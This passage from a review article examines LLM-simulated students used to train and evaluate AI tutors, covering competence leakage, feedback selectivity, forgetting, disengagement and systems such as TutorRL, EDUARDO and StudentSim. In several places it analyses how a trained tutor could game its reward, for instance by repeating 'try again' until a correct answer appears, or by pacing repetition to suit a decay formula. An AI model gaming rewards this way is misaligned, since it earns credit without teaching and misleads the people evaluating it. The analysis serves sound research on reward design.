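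Over a long training run, a tutor could still learn to make specific comments, since these work better than generic ones, but it would gain very little from making the right ones. A judge that checks the tutor's mathematics might not correct this, because the comment about splitting up the terms inside the absolute value bars is true and could pass the check while being useless to the pupil.

These figures don't carry over directly to TutorRL and EDUARDO. Do and colleagues assigned the model a wrong answer to a problem that it could often solve. In Chen and colleagues' test, it solved 63.8% of the MalruleLib problems correctly, close to its flip rate of 59% after generic feedback. This agreement may be a coincidence, since gpt-oss-120b solved 65% in the same test but flipped 93% of the time, perhaps because the two studies marked answers differently. In EDUARDO, the student makes its own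 errors, and it answers the median training problem correctly only 19% of the time before tutoring. Telling it to try again doesn't supply missing knowledge, so a good explanation should help more there.

"Try again" could still work for another reason. A tutor that can recognise a correct answer can keep rejecting attempts until one appears. If each attempt independently has a 19% chance of being right, the chance of at least one right answer in three attempts is 1 − 0.81³, or about 47%. The true figure is probably lower, because a model often repeats what it has already written. Once the student has a correct solution in its own words, it can copy it in TutorRL's test or imitate it in EDUARDO's, so the tutor could earn reward without diagnosing the student's error.

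Two earlier results are consistent with the reward neglecting diagnosis but don't prove it, since both have other possible explanations. EDUARDO's student gained 0.10 from an untrained tutor, even though most of the tutor's messages arrived empty. Reinforcement learning also left TutorRL's tutors slightly worse at locating mistakes.

The natural check would be to give a frozen student the three kinds of feedback on its own errors. But writing targeted feedback requires knowing which misconception caused each error, and a small model's errors may be too inconsistent to reflect any misconception.

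### Training the student to be selective

Do and colleagues also tried to fix the role-playing student. For each problem and each kind of feedback, they had GPT-4o-mini write three examples of an ideal response. The student was supposed to correct itself and explain why after targeted feedback. After misaligned or generic feedback, it was supposed to defend its answer, keep it without much comment or become confused. GPT-4o-mini then checked the examples and discarded those that broke these rules, which left 7,096 for MalruleLib and 6,038 for Eedi.

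Supervised fine-tuning on these examples produced large gains in SFS over the same models with the more reflective prompt:

| Model | Gain on MalruleLib | Gain on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.555 | 0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.447 | 0.090 |

The fine-tuned students flipped much less often after misaligned and generic feedback, but still usually corrected themselves when the feedback was relevant. Much of the improvement remained when the researchers trained on one set of problems and tested on the other, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The gain was small for Llama 3.1 8B on Eedi, where the misaligned comment addresses another wrong option in the same question and the two misconceptions can be hard to tell apart.

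The researchers then continued training with GRPO, the method that TutorRL uses for its tutor, but this time with the student as the model in training. A flip earns +1 after targeted feedback and −0.5 after either of the other kinds. Not flipping earns the same amounts with the signs reversed. If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the average reward is

$$\frac{(2F_T - 1) + (0.5 - F_M) + (0.5 - F_G)}{3} = \frac{2}{3}\left[F_T - \frac{F_M + F_G}{2}\right]$$

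The reward is two thirds of the SFS, so raising it also raises the score. GRPO improved on fine-tuning more consistently than direct preference optimization did. In three of the four combinations of model and problem set, GRPO raised the flip rate after targeted feedback but not after misaligned feedback. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B on Eedi, it raised both. Most of the improvement still came from fine-tuning, including the full gain of 0.555.

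The repair shows that a model can learn to respond selectively, but not that it now responds like a child, because every example of good student behaviour came from GPT-4o-mini following a rule the researchers wrote. Under that rule, a student never finds its own mistake when asked to look again. Real students sometimes do, and a tutor trained against the repaired student would earn little reward for giving them the chance. The rule also treats one relevant comment as enough to clear up a misconception, which must be optimistic for many pupils.

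The repaired student can also still solve most of the problems, and a tutor trained against it would learn whatever prompts the student to reveal the answer. The tutor might have to diagnose the misconception, or it might only have to sound like gpt-oss-120b, which wrote the targeted comments for both training and testing. Do and colleagues didn't train a tutor against the repaired student, so their results don't show which is true.

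### Knowledge that the student should not have

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the underlying difficulty the competence paradox. A model with extensive knowledge has to imitate someone who knows little, and it can't discard that knowledge. Its mistakes may therefore be superficial changes to an expert's reasoning rather than results of a learner's beliefs. They argue for this view but don't measure the effect.

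They require three things of a simulated student. It should apply its misconception wherever the misconception is relevant. Its mistakes should follow from what it supposedly knows, and should stay consistent across similar problems and throughout a conversation. Where the misconception isn't relevant, it should perform at its assumed level, neither like an expert nor at random.

Yuan and colleagues also want designers to state what the student knows, where its errors come from and how its knowledge changes. They grade these statements from E0, where the designer specifies nothing, to E4, where data from real learners determine both what the student knows and how its knowledge develops. A student with an explicit, stable misconception is E3, and MalruleLib's programs fit that description. EDUARDO's student has no persona or assigned misconceptions, so it would be E0. The criticism implied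 by that grade is fair, because nobody can say in advance which mistakes the student will make. But its ignorance is real on the problems it fails, so it avoids part of the paradox.

The paradox shows up as competence leakage. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, looked for it in 3,339 utterances by simulated pupils from 130 practice sessions with teachers, covering grade 1 addition, grade 3 subtraction and a grade 5 science task. The pupil used knowledge or methods it shouldn't have had in 66.9% of the violations in the subtraction sessions, 55.4% of those in science and 36.5% of those in addition. In a smaller share of violations, the pupil noticed its own misconception or learned something when it was supposed to stay the same.

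These are shares of violations, not of everything the pupils said. The researchers selected only sessions where people had already found at least one violation, so the study can't show how common leakage is.

They then recreated moments at which OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat had leaked knowledge, and varied how much of the conversation the model saw. In the subtraction task, it leaked again in 61.7% of cases when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 88.3% when the researchers replayed the original conversation. This suggests that testing a simulator with single questions understates the problem, although replaying conversations in which this model had already failed was likely to produce the failure again. When the model wrote its side of the conversation from scratch, the rate was 70.0%, only moderately above the single-question rate.

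More capable models generally leaked less in this study, whereas Do and colleagues found that they were worse at maintaining misconceptions. The difference may come from the instructions, since Xu and colleagues' pupils had a profile that spelled out what they knew and misunderstood, while Do and colleagues gave the model only a wrong answer. A more capable model is better at following a detailed profile, but also at solving the problem. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 kept correcting flawed work despite clear instructions not to. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, and GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversations when it reasoned at length.

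The two studies also differ in how the student is supposed to behave. Xu and colleagues count it as a violation when the student learns from the teacher, because their simulations require the misconception to last for the whole session. That suits teachers practising how to uncover a student's thinking, but such a student would be useless as a source of reward, since its score would stay the same however well the tutor taught.

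### Predicting the learner instead of playing one

In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the paradox by asking the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular student will do next, rather than to act as a weak student. The model no longer has to suppress its knowledge of the correct method, because it needs that knowledge to work out where the student will go wrong.

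HACHIMI-II first summarises the student's past work and adds a matching persona from a large collection. For each new problem or tutor turn, it predicts what the student can manage, how confident they will be, and whether and where they will make an error. Fixed rules turn these predictions into limits on the reply, such as "one sentence" or "one error at this step". The model then writes the reply within those limits.

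In one example problem, someone walks 300 metres at 10 metres per minute and returns at 15, so the average speed is 12. HACHIMI-II predicted from a real pupil's record that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, while three role-playing methods answered 12. The pupil did get the problem wrong, but the data record only whether an answer was right, so we don't know whether the pupil wrote 12.5.

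Jiang and colleagues also tested the method on real tutoring dialogues from Eedi and Khan Academy. On turns where the real student made an error, students simulated by the role-playing methods made none 82 to 93% of the time. HACHIMI-II reproduced 31.5% of the real errors in the Eedi dialogues and 56.5% in the Khan Academy ones, compared with 17.2% and 11.0% for the best role-playing method. A judge model counted a real error as reproduced if the simulated error involved the same type of knowledge, stage of the solution and kind of cause. These categories are broad, so a match doesn't mean the real and simulated students made the same mistake.

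HACHIMI-II also makes errors that the real student didn't make. Calculated from the paper's combined scores, the share of its errors that matched one the real student made was about 37% in the Eedi dialogues and about 25% in the Khan Academy dialogues. Its higher figure on the Khan Academy data therefore comes partly from making errors more often.

Removing the step that predicts the student's state improved the method's agreement with real Eedi students on whether a turn was correct, incorrect or neither, but the method then reproduced only 9.9% of their errors. Most turns in these dialogues contain no error, so a simulator that seldom makes one can score well on overall agreement. Checking whether simulated misconceptions are realistic therefore requires evaluating the errors separately.

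These results concern the student's next turn in a real conversation. Jiang and colleagues didn't let their simulated student hold a whole dialogue, and they didn't test whether it responds differently to relevant and irrelevant feedback. As a source of reward, the simulated student would also share a weakness with the predictor LLMKT, because a tutor could raise its score with dialogues that merely look effective.

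## Checking forgetting, effort and everyday student behavior

Most of what students type to a tutor contains no misconception. They give a number, say "yes", admit they're lost or mention something unrelated. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee, Woodhead and Lan checked how well language models reproduce this behavior by comparing simulated turns with what a real student wrote at the same point in the conversation.

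The 1,911 conversations come from Eedi. In each one, a middle-school student in the United Kingdom works on a multiple-choice maths problem and chats with a trained human tutor. Conversations average 23 turns, student and tutor together, and the student's turns average four words. The researchers kept 382 conversations for testing. At every student turn, a simulator was given the problem and the real conversation so far, and it wrote the student's next turn. The real turn then replaced the simulated one, so a bad prediction didn't affect later ones.

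Seven scores, each between 0 and 1, compare a simulated turn with the real one:

- Acts: whether both turns do the same kind of thing. The five kinds are answering a maths question, saying that one doesn't understand, seeking information, going off topic and acknowledging what the tutor said.
- Correctness: whether both replies to a tutor's question are right or both are wrong.
- Errors: whether the simulated student makes the same error, counted only where the real student made one.
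- Knowledge: whether the two turns change a knowledge-tracing model's estimate of the student's mastery by a similar amount.
- Meaning: the similarity of numerical representations of the two texts.
- Wording: ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the real turn's word sequence the simulated turn contains.
- Tutor's reply: how probable the simulated turn makes the words that the human tutor actually wrote next.

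The knowledge score should be interpreted with caution. The researchers sorted changes in estimated mastery into five equally large groups, from the biggest drop to the biggest rise. The score is 1 if the real and simulated turns fall into the same group and drops by 0.25 for each group between them. A simulator whose turns always landed in the middle group would score 0.70 on average. The tracing model is also weak, with an AUC of 0.66.

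### Prompted and fine-tuned students

The simplest simulator was GPT-4.1 with a lightly adapted version of TutorRL's student prompt. Three variants each added something to the prompt: a personality profile, a similar conversation as an example, or a summary of the student's behavior in the conversation being tested. The summary deliberately gives away the behavior being tested to show the most that prompting can achieve, though the other two variants also draw on the full conversation. Another simulator used GPT-5 mini with reasoning and a description of the scoring criteria instead of this added information.

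The researchers also fine-tuned two small Llama models on the real student turns. They then sampled four candidate turns at each point, ranked them by the average of the seven scores, and used DPO to train the models on the resulting preference pairs. They describe DPO as offline reinforcement learning.

| Simulator | Acts | Correctness | Errors | Knowledge | Meaning | Wording | Tutor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
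| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, personality | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, example | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, summary (cheat) | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
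| The same after DPO | 67.6% | 57.5% | 5.8% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| The same after DPO | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Fine-tuning clearly made the simulated students act and write more like the real ones, even though the fine-tuned models are far smaller than GPT-4.1. The prompted models scored higher on correctness, mainly because they nearly always answered correctly, and so did most real students. DPO added little and slightly reduced the share of errors reproduced. The researchers suspect that DPO had almost no good examples to learn from because the fine-tuned models so rarely reproduced the real students' errors.

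All the simulators are bad at reproducing students' errors. The best fine-tuned model reproduces about one in twelve, and GPT-4.1 reproduces fewer than one in five, even when given a summary of the student's behavior.

Three people with experience teaching maths also compared 190 turns. They judged that the 8B model trained with DPO matched the real student's act 79% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1 with the prompt alone. But they labelled 71 to 83% of turns as attempts at a maths answer, so a simulator that always attempted an answer would probably have done about as well as the DPO model.

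### What fine-tuning left unrealistic

The prompted models wrote more formally and at greater length than real students. GPT-4.1, prompted with an example, averaged 10.9 words per turn. In one typical conversation, the tutor offers to leave the student to enter an answer. The real student replies "yes", the fine-tuned model replies "yes thank you", and GPT-5 mini writes a punctuated sentence that names option D. The prompted models also sought information too often, and too rarely went off topic, acknowledged a remark or said that they didn't understand. Fine-tuning brought the last three behaviors close to the real rates.

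However, the 8B model after DPO averaged only 2.3 words, about half the real students' average, and almost never sought information. The fine-tuned models also seldom made typos and varied little from one simulated student to another, whereas some real students write a lot and some sound helpless throughout. Both kinds of simulator were also right too often.

Part of the problem is that matching a student's next turn and behaving realistically over a whole conversation are different goals. If students ask a question in one turn out of ten and nothing in the conversation shows which one, the best prediction for each turn is that they won't ask. A simulator that follows this rule gets the highest score but never asks a question. When the researchers sampled replies at random instead of always taking the most probable words, the turns became longer and more varied, but the scores fell considerably.

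EDUARDO would also have a problem if its simulated student wrote as briefly as real students do. In the masked post-test, the simulated student sees only its own words, and 62% of the real turns on Eedi have three words or fewer. Its input would then be little more than a few numbers and a "yes". A real student who types "yes" may still remember the tutor's explanation. More realistic writing could therefore make the test of learning less realistic, unless the simulated student also had some form of memory.

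### Profiles drawn from a student's history

The fine-tuned students may be so uniform because they are given no information about the individual student before the conversation starts. Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Am I?*, supplied this information from the records of 670 students on a maths platform. The records contain 1,775 tutoring dialogues and 66,705 answers to practice questions, or about 100 answers per student.

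One model summarizes a student's eight latest answers and three latest dialogues in a profile. The profile covers the student's mastery of each skill, how that mastery has changed, recurring misconceptions, habits in dialogue and writing style. A second model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, uses the profile to predict the student's turns in a later dialogue.

The researchers further trained the simulator with DPO to make the student's real turn more probable than turns written from the profiles of students with a different level of mastery. They also further trained the profile writer with GRPO, rewarding each profile according to how probable it made the student's real turns in the later dialogue. In one case, the profile listed no recurring misconception before this training, but afterwards it recorded trouble with square numbers and typical phrases such as "am i correct".

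They tested the system on students whose records it had not seen in training.

| Simulator | Acts | Correctness | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with the student's history in its prompt | 49.5% | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned without history | 58.6% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned with recent history | 60.2% | 47.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with trained profiles | 64.4% | 51.6% | 14.9% |

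Adding the history alone helped very little, and most of the improvement came with the trained profiles. Knowledge and behavior also seemed connected. On one split of the data, leaving the student's dialogue habits and writing style out of the profile lowered the match on acts from 60.5 to 57.8%, as expected. It also slightly lowered the match on errors, though that difference is small enough to be chance. Duan and colleagues suggest that students who know the material ask for help less often, so a record of a student's knowledge can help the simulator predict behavior, and vice versa.

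This is real progress on individual differences, but the simulator still misses 85% of students' errors. It also predicts only single turns in actual conversations. A tutor being trained would steer the conversation differently, and nobody knows whether the profile would still describe the student.

### A frozen student can't forget

Suppose a frozen student solves 4 of 16 test questions before a dialogue and 8 afterwards. If it retakes the test a week later with the dialogue still in its input, its expected score is still 8. Without the dialogue, its expected score is 4. A person would normally score somewhere in between, depending partly on how well they understood the lesson and whether they had used it since.

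An immediate post-test can't distinguish lasting learning from short-term use of information the student can still see. EDUARDO's new problem and its mask don't solve this, because neither adds a delay in which the student could forget. The tutor gets no reward for returning to an idea after a break or for making the student recall it without notes. Yuan and colleagues, who described the competence paradox, argue that a simulator for training adaptive tutors has to model forgetting as well as learning, because such a tutor's choices depend on how the student changes.

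One way to produce forgetting is to keep a score for what the student knows and reduce it over time. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Imperfect Learner*, built such a simulator, SimLearner, for primary-school science. After each lesson, a language model summarizes the conversation and rates how well the student showed that they understood each concept. The program then updates the student's mastery of a concept, μ, by the rule

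$$\mu_{t+1} = 0.95\,\mu_t + 0.25\,w$$

where *w* is the understanding shown in the lesson. A concept that doesn't come up loses 5% of its score per lesson, so a mastery of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after about 14 lessons. The researchers call this a naive mechanism and mention that a forgetting curve of the kind Ebbinghaus measured could replace it. The rule also counts lessons, not days. A student would forget nothing over the summer holidays but a great deal during a busy week.

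A low score only changes the prompt, which lists concepts the student supposedly doesn't know. The language model still has the knowledge, so this forgetting is role-play and carries the same risk of competence leakage as any other assigned ignorance. Liu and colleagues tested how well it works by declaring one concept unknown and asking ten questions about it, some of them designed to tempt the student into showing the knowledge. Qwen3-8B revealed it in 51% of replies, Gemma 2 9B in 23% and the GPT models in about 11%.

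The researchers checked SimLearner against the American science curriculum for grades 1 to 5, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge model. Its simulated students covered 77 to 92% of what the standards expect for their grade, whereas students without the memory system reached 179% in grade 1. The memory system therefore keeps a simulated first-grader from showing knowledge well beyond first grade. The evaluation includes no data on what children remember, so it doesn't show that they forget 5% per lesson.

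LearnerAgent, a year-long simulation, uses memories that don't decay over time. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents*, had four copies of Qwen2.5-7B study English grammar for China's university entrance exam. Each copy's short-term memory held the last three turns of conversation, and its long-term memory stored summaries, test answers and reflections. A program retrieved the parts of long-term memory relevant to the current task. A learner could still lose information if a summary left it out or the program didn't retrieve it.

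Three of the learners had a persona: "Deep", "Surface" or "Lazy". The Surface learner was prompted to apply old solutions to similar questions instead of analyzing them again, and the Deep learner was prompted to do the opposite. The researchers report that the three behaved much like the corresponding types of human learner, citing results on trap questions, which resemble earlier exercises but have different answers. The Deep learner did best on these, and the Surface learner often repeated the old answer. Given the prompts, this result shows that the models followed instructions. The study doesn't compare the learners' scores or memory with those of real students.

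*Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) describes a memory system called Agent4Edu, which moves facts into longer-term memory when the simulated student encounters them again. When the simulated student's response differs from the real student's, the system writes a correction into its memory. This ties the simulator to real answers, but matching those answers doesn't establish that it forgets at the right rate. The review also cites an earlier one that found no formal validation in almost half of the studies of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019.

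None of the rewards in TutorRL, EDUARDO or StudentSim's chess experiment includes forgetting. Adding it would require a decay rule, a test of the student after a simulated delay, and evidence of which kinds of teaching slow forgetting. If the rule were just a fixed 5% loss, a tutor could learn to repeat material at intervals that suit the formula rather than real students.

### Effort and asking for help

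Real students guess, stall, ask for the answer and leave, but Yuan and colleagues observe that simulated students tend to be uniformly cooperative "good students". They distinguish three ways students deal with help. Instrumental help-seekers want to understand how to solve the problem, executive help-seekers want someone to solve it for them, and avoidant students need help but don't ask. Which one a student chooses depends on confidence, anxiety and how embarrassing it would be to ask.

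In the Eedi comparison, the prompted models sought information too often and rarely drifted off topic. But the category for seeking information includes any question about the maths, so the comparison doesn't distinguish students who want an explanation from those who just want the answer. The researchers didn't measure emotion, and Duan and colleagues leave it to future work to predict when a student will ask a tutor for help.

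In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?* (Martynova, Macina and colleagues, 2025), expert teachers tutored simulated students and judged how realistic they were. According to the Eedi researchers, the teachers' signs of realism included the pattern of errors, whether knowledge built up consistently, and how the student asked questions and wrote. They also report that asking too few questions was among the common flaws the study identified. GPT-4.1 asked too many questions on Eedi, while the fine-tuned models hardly asked any, so this flaw evidently varies with the model and the prompt.

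Telling a model to be lazy doesn't reliably make it act lazy. Before each monthly exam, the LearnerAgent students could choose to review their notes or rest. In the main runs, even the Lazy learner mostly chose to review, and it rested only slightly more than the others. In runs that used Llama 3.1 8B for the students, the Lazy learner differed more clearly from the others.

However, when two of the same learners debated an exam question they had answered differently, a learner that was wrong adopted the other's correct answer only 17 to 22% of the time. The students in the previous section, by contrast, dropped an assigned mistake as soon as a teacher objected. The debating learners were defending answers they had reached themselves, and they faced a classmate instead of a teacher. Either difference could explain the gap, but the result gives some support to the idea that a model's own errors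 are harder to correct than role-played ones.

Persona prompts are no more reliable for setting a student's level. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) found that strong models without guidance outscored the average student in every grade. Prompting for a particular grade level changed the scores, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across all grades and both subjects.

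*Simulating Disengaged Students to Evaluate LLM-based Tutors* (2026) proposes a test of tutors that focuses on low student effort. Its simulated students can be engaged, off task, "gaming" (exploiting the tutor to get answers without learning), "wheel-spinning" (working without making progress) or a mixture. The protocol checks whether the simulated students behave as intended and scores tutors on the relevance of their replies, the support they give and whether they regain the student's attention. It also checks whether the best tutor for an engaged student is still the best for the others. The test is meant for evaluating tutors before release, not for training them.

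TutorRL and EDUARDO measure answer leakage, which is how often the tutor gives away the solution, with a simulated student whose prompt encourages cooperation. A teenager who games the tutor by typing "just tell me" five times applies pressure that may never have occurred in its training. The leakage rates from simulated dialogues could therefore be too low for such students, even if the judge models count every case correctly.

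### How quitting changes which tutor is better

In TutorRL and EDUARDO, the student cannot leave, so the tutor loses nothing by asking an extra question as long as it helps a little.

One hypothetical tutor asks three questions and raises the student's solve rate by 25 percentage points. Another asks ten, works through the problem more thoroughly and raises the rate by 45 points. With a student that never tires, the second tutor's gain is 20 points larger, so training will favor it.

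Now suppose the student may leave at each question instead of answering, and a student who leaves early gains nothing. If the chance of leaving is *q* each time, the student finishes *n* questions with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The expected gain is this probability times the gain from the full conversation.

| Chance of leaving at each question | Students who finish 3 questions | Expected gain | Students who finish 10 questions | Expected gain |
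|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25.0 points | 100% | 45.0 points |
| 5% | 86% | 21.4 points | 60% | 26.9 points |
| 10% | 73% | 18.2 points | 35% | 15.7 points |
| 15% | 61% | 15.4 points | 20% | 8.9 points |

If an unfinished conversation is worth nothing, which is a harsh assumption, the shorter lesson becomes better once the chance of the student leaving exceeds about 8% per question. If each answered question instead contributes an equal share of its tutor's total gain, the ten-question tutor stays ahead until that chance reaches almost 20%. Above that, the shorter lesson is better because its gain per question is higher.

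A real student's chance of leaving would also depend on what the tutor says. An easy first question might keep a discouraged student in the conversation, while a fourth request to justify a correct answer might make a student leave. A tutor trained only with students who never leave can't learn these effects. EDUARDO's training made its largest tutor's conversations longer and eliminated the independent work it used to assign, but the reward couldn't reflect whether real students would tolerate those changes.

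Some rewards do include a weak proxy for effort. Nam and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.9 for each turn. For a student who would eventually succeed, this lowers the expected reward exactly as much as a 10% chance each turn that the student quits and the reward is zero. But the discount is the same whether the tutor is encouraging or tedious. The table shows how close the tutor-training systems described so far come to including each trait.

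| Student trait | Closest that a tutor's reward comes to including it |
|---|---|
| Forgetting | No system includes it; tests follow directly after the dialogue |
| Asking for help, or for the answer | No system scores it; TutorRL and EDUARDO penalize giving the answer away, whether or not the student asked |
| Going off topic | Nam and colleagues prompt the student to be easily distracted, and lost turns reduce the reward |
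| Getting tired and leaving | Nam and colleagues' discount; TutorRL's small bonus for ending before the turn limit |
| Frustration | *PEARL*'s reward model scores emotional support from the dialogue, not whether the student keeps trying |

*Learning to Prompt* (2026), which concerns an adaptive tutor for high-school students, also aims for engagement. To reward a tutor for keeping students engaged, a designer would need to know how the tutor's choices affect the chance that students leave. The Eedi conversations are a poor source for this because the shortest has ten turns, so a simulator trained on them would have no examples of students giving up after the second question.

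## Training the simulated student on real learners' records

The fine-tuned students in the Eedi research reproduced few real errors and varied little from one another. *StudentSim*, published in September 2026 by a team based mainly at Microsoft Research, trains a separate simulator for each learner to answer as that learner would and to revise its answers after guidance from a tutor. The researchers simulated 30 chess players on the website Lichess, 15 learners of English as a second language and 15 math students. They then used a simulated chess player to reward a tutor.

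### Learning from few records per person

Most learners leave too few records to train a model on. The English essays come from a collection of 620,206 essays by 116,312 learners. The median learner wrote three essays, and a third of learners wrote only one. A language model fine-tuned on three essays would mostly memorize them.

StudentSim therefore trains in two stages. In the first, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B learns from many people's pooled records in one subject. This teaches it the common mistakes, the expected form of an answer and how to use a tutor's guidance. In the second, a copy of that model trains further on one person's records.

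| | Chess | English writing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the pool | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Pooled records | 100,000 | 7,800 | 23,400 |
| People simulated individually | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Records per individual | 1,000 | 73 | 153 |
| Training updates per individual | 12 | about 30 | 3 |

To check whether pooling helps, the researchers replaced the pool with one player's 1,000 records repeated 100 times, which kept the number of updates the same. Across three players, the share of moves the simulator predicted correctly fell from 51.3% to 46.0%. Other people's games evidently help predict a player's moves.

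The paper doesn't report how well the pooled simulator predicts each person before the second stage, so we don't know how much the individual training adds. In mathematics, the individual training consists of only three updates, which can't change the model much.

The simulated individuals also had unusually long records, because the researchers chose the most active learners. The 15 English learners wrote between 84 and 141 essays each, so the results don't show how well the method would work for someone who had written only three. For a learner with no records, the simulator is the same as the pooled one.

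### How closely the simulators match individuals

The researchers trained the simulator on each person's earlier records and tested it on later ones, using two measures. Behavioral fidelity compares the simulator's unaided answers with the person's. In chess and mathematics, it is the share of test problems on which the two give the same answer, right or wrong. For guidance responsiveness, the simulator receives a problem the person got wrong, the person's answer and a tutor's guidance. The score is the share of cases in which it then answers correctly.

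One comparison model was GPT-5.4, released by OpenAI in March 2026, which played the student from a written profile. The other was a smaller model. In chess it was Maia2, which predicts the moves of human players at a given rating but can't read guidance, and in the other subjects it was Qwen3-4B without the training.

| | Smaller model | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, chess | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
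| Fidelity, English writing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Fidelity, mathematics | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Responsiveness, chess | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Responsiveness, English writing | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Responsiveness, mathematics | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim leads in every row, and repeating the training three times barely changed its scores. But its large lead over GPT-5.4 in chess fidelity is partly due to extra information in its prompt, which lists the five moves Maia2 rates most likely, with their probabilities. The researchers left this list out of GPT-5.4's prompt so that its score would reflect only its own model of the player.

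The comparison with Maia2 is more informative, because StudentSim can see Maia2's suggestions and still predicts about six more moves in a hundred correctly. In one position, three players chose three different moves. Maia2 predicted the same move for all three, while each player's own simulator predicted the move that player made. The example shows what individual training is meant to achieve, but it was hand-picked, and on average the simulators miss about half the moves.

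The mathematics result is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always chose the correct answer would have higher fidelity than StudentSim without using any information about the student. Each test problem has up to four options: the student's own answer and the answers other students gave most often. The student's answer was correct in 70.6% of cases, so the program would have a fidelity of 0.71, compared with StudentSim's 0.64. It would also have a perfect responsiveness score.

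A program that never made a mistake would be useless as a simulated student. The paper doesn't report how often StudentSim predicted the student's answer when that answer was wrong, which is the figure that would matter most for a tutor.

For English writing, the researchers compare how often errors occur. If a type of error occurs *a* times per 100 words in the simulated essay and *b* times in the real one, the similarity is

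$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

The fidelity score compares the error rates of the simulated and real learners, so six errors against eight gives a similarity of 0.75. Half the score comes from the total error rate, and the other half averages this similarity over seven error types, such as misspelling and grammar. A simulated learner can therefore score well by misspelling as many words as the real learner does, even if the words are quite different.

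### What guidance responsiveness leaves out

Responsiveness measures whether the simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance, not whether it does what the real student did. The chess and math records don't include students' responses to guidance, because no tutor commented on the mistakes at the time. Language models that had the correct answers wrote the guidance later, with GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 used for chess and GPT-5.4 for math. For English writing, the researchers used templates to turn human teachers' corrections into guidance.

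The simulators also trained on examples in which guidance always succeeds, each ending with the engine's best move, the right option or the teacher's correction. In chess, responsiveness was 0.17 without any of these examples and 0.83 with just 2.5% of them included. The simulators learned to accept help, but the records don't show that the 60 people accept it to the same degree.

The researchers defend the measure by citing dynamic assessment, which scores what a learner can do with help against a fixed standard. They also argue that a tutor's reward has to depend on whether the student reached the answer the tutor was guiding it toward. They acknowledge that only studies with real students can show how each student would have responded.

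Their argument is reasonable up to a point, since a student who ignores all guidance can't supply a useful reward. But a high score doesn't show that the content of the guidance mattered. Do and colleagues measure that with the Selective Flip Score. GPT-5.4's lower score in mathematics could even reflect more realistic behavior, because some real students stay wrong after a good explanation.

However, a simulator used for reward doesn't necessarily have to resist bad guidance. If a tutor recommends a losing chess move and the simulator plays it, the reward falls, as it should. The reward is misleading when bad guidance leads to a good answer. Chess is relatively safe because the untrained Qwen3-4B can't reliably choose even legal moves, so its trained version is unlikely to find the best move 91% of the time without using the guidance. Mathematics is riskier, since the untrained model already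 picks the right option 61% of the time.

Even in chess, the guidance often contains the answer. One of the researchers' four styles of guidance corrects the error directly by naming the best move. The Socratic style uses questions instead. In one test position, a player had pushed a pawn and missed a much stronger queen check. The Socratic guidance prompted the student to compare the pawn move with a queen check from the queenside, without naming the square. StudentSim found the right square, while GPT-5.4 chose a different one.

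| Style of chess guidance | GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the error directly | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Compares possible moves | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Explains the strategic plan | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Asks Socratic questions | 0.52 | 0.76 |

StudentSim's lead is largest for the less direct styles of guidance, so it has learned to do more than copy a named move. It may also have learned to switch to another of Maia2's suggestions whenever a tutor objects. Giving StudentSim guidance meant for a different position would test this.

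Another problem is that the math score varied between two runs of the same trained model. On a sample of 315 problems, its responsiveness was 0.565 the first time and 0.952 the second. The researchers attribute this to small rounding differences in the computation and report that the score on the full set of 879 problems is stable. But at least 122 answers must have changed between the two runs, which is a lot to attribute to borderline cases.

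### Training the chess tutor

In the chess experiment, the tutor explains a real player's mistake, and its reward depends on how much better Stockfish rates the simulator's revised move. The tutor is Qwen3-VL-8B, which can read an image of the board and has already learned from examples of chess guidance.

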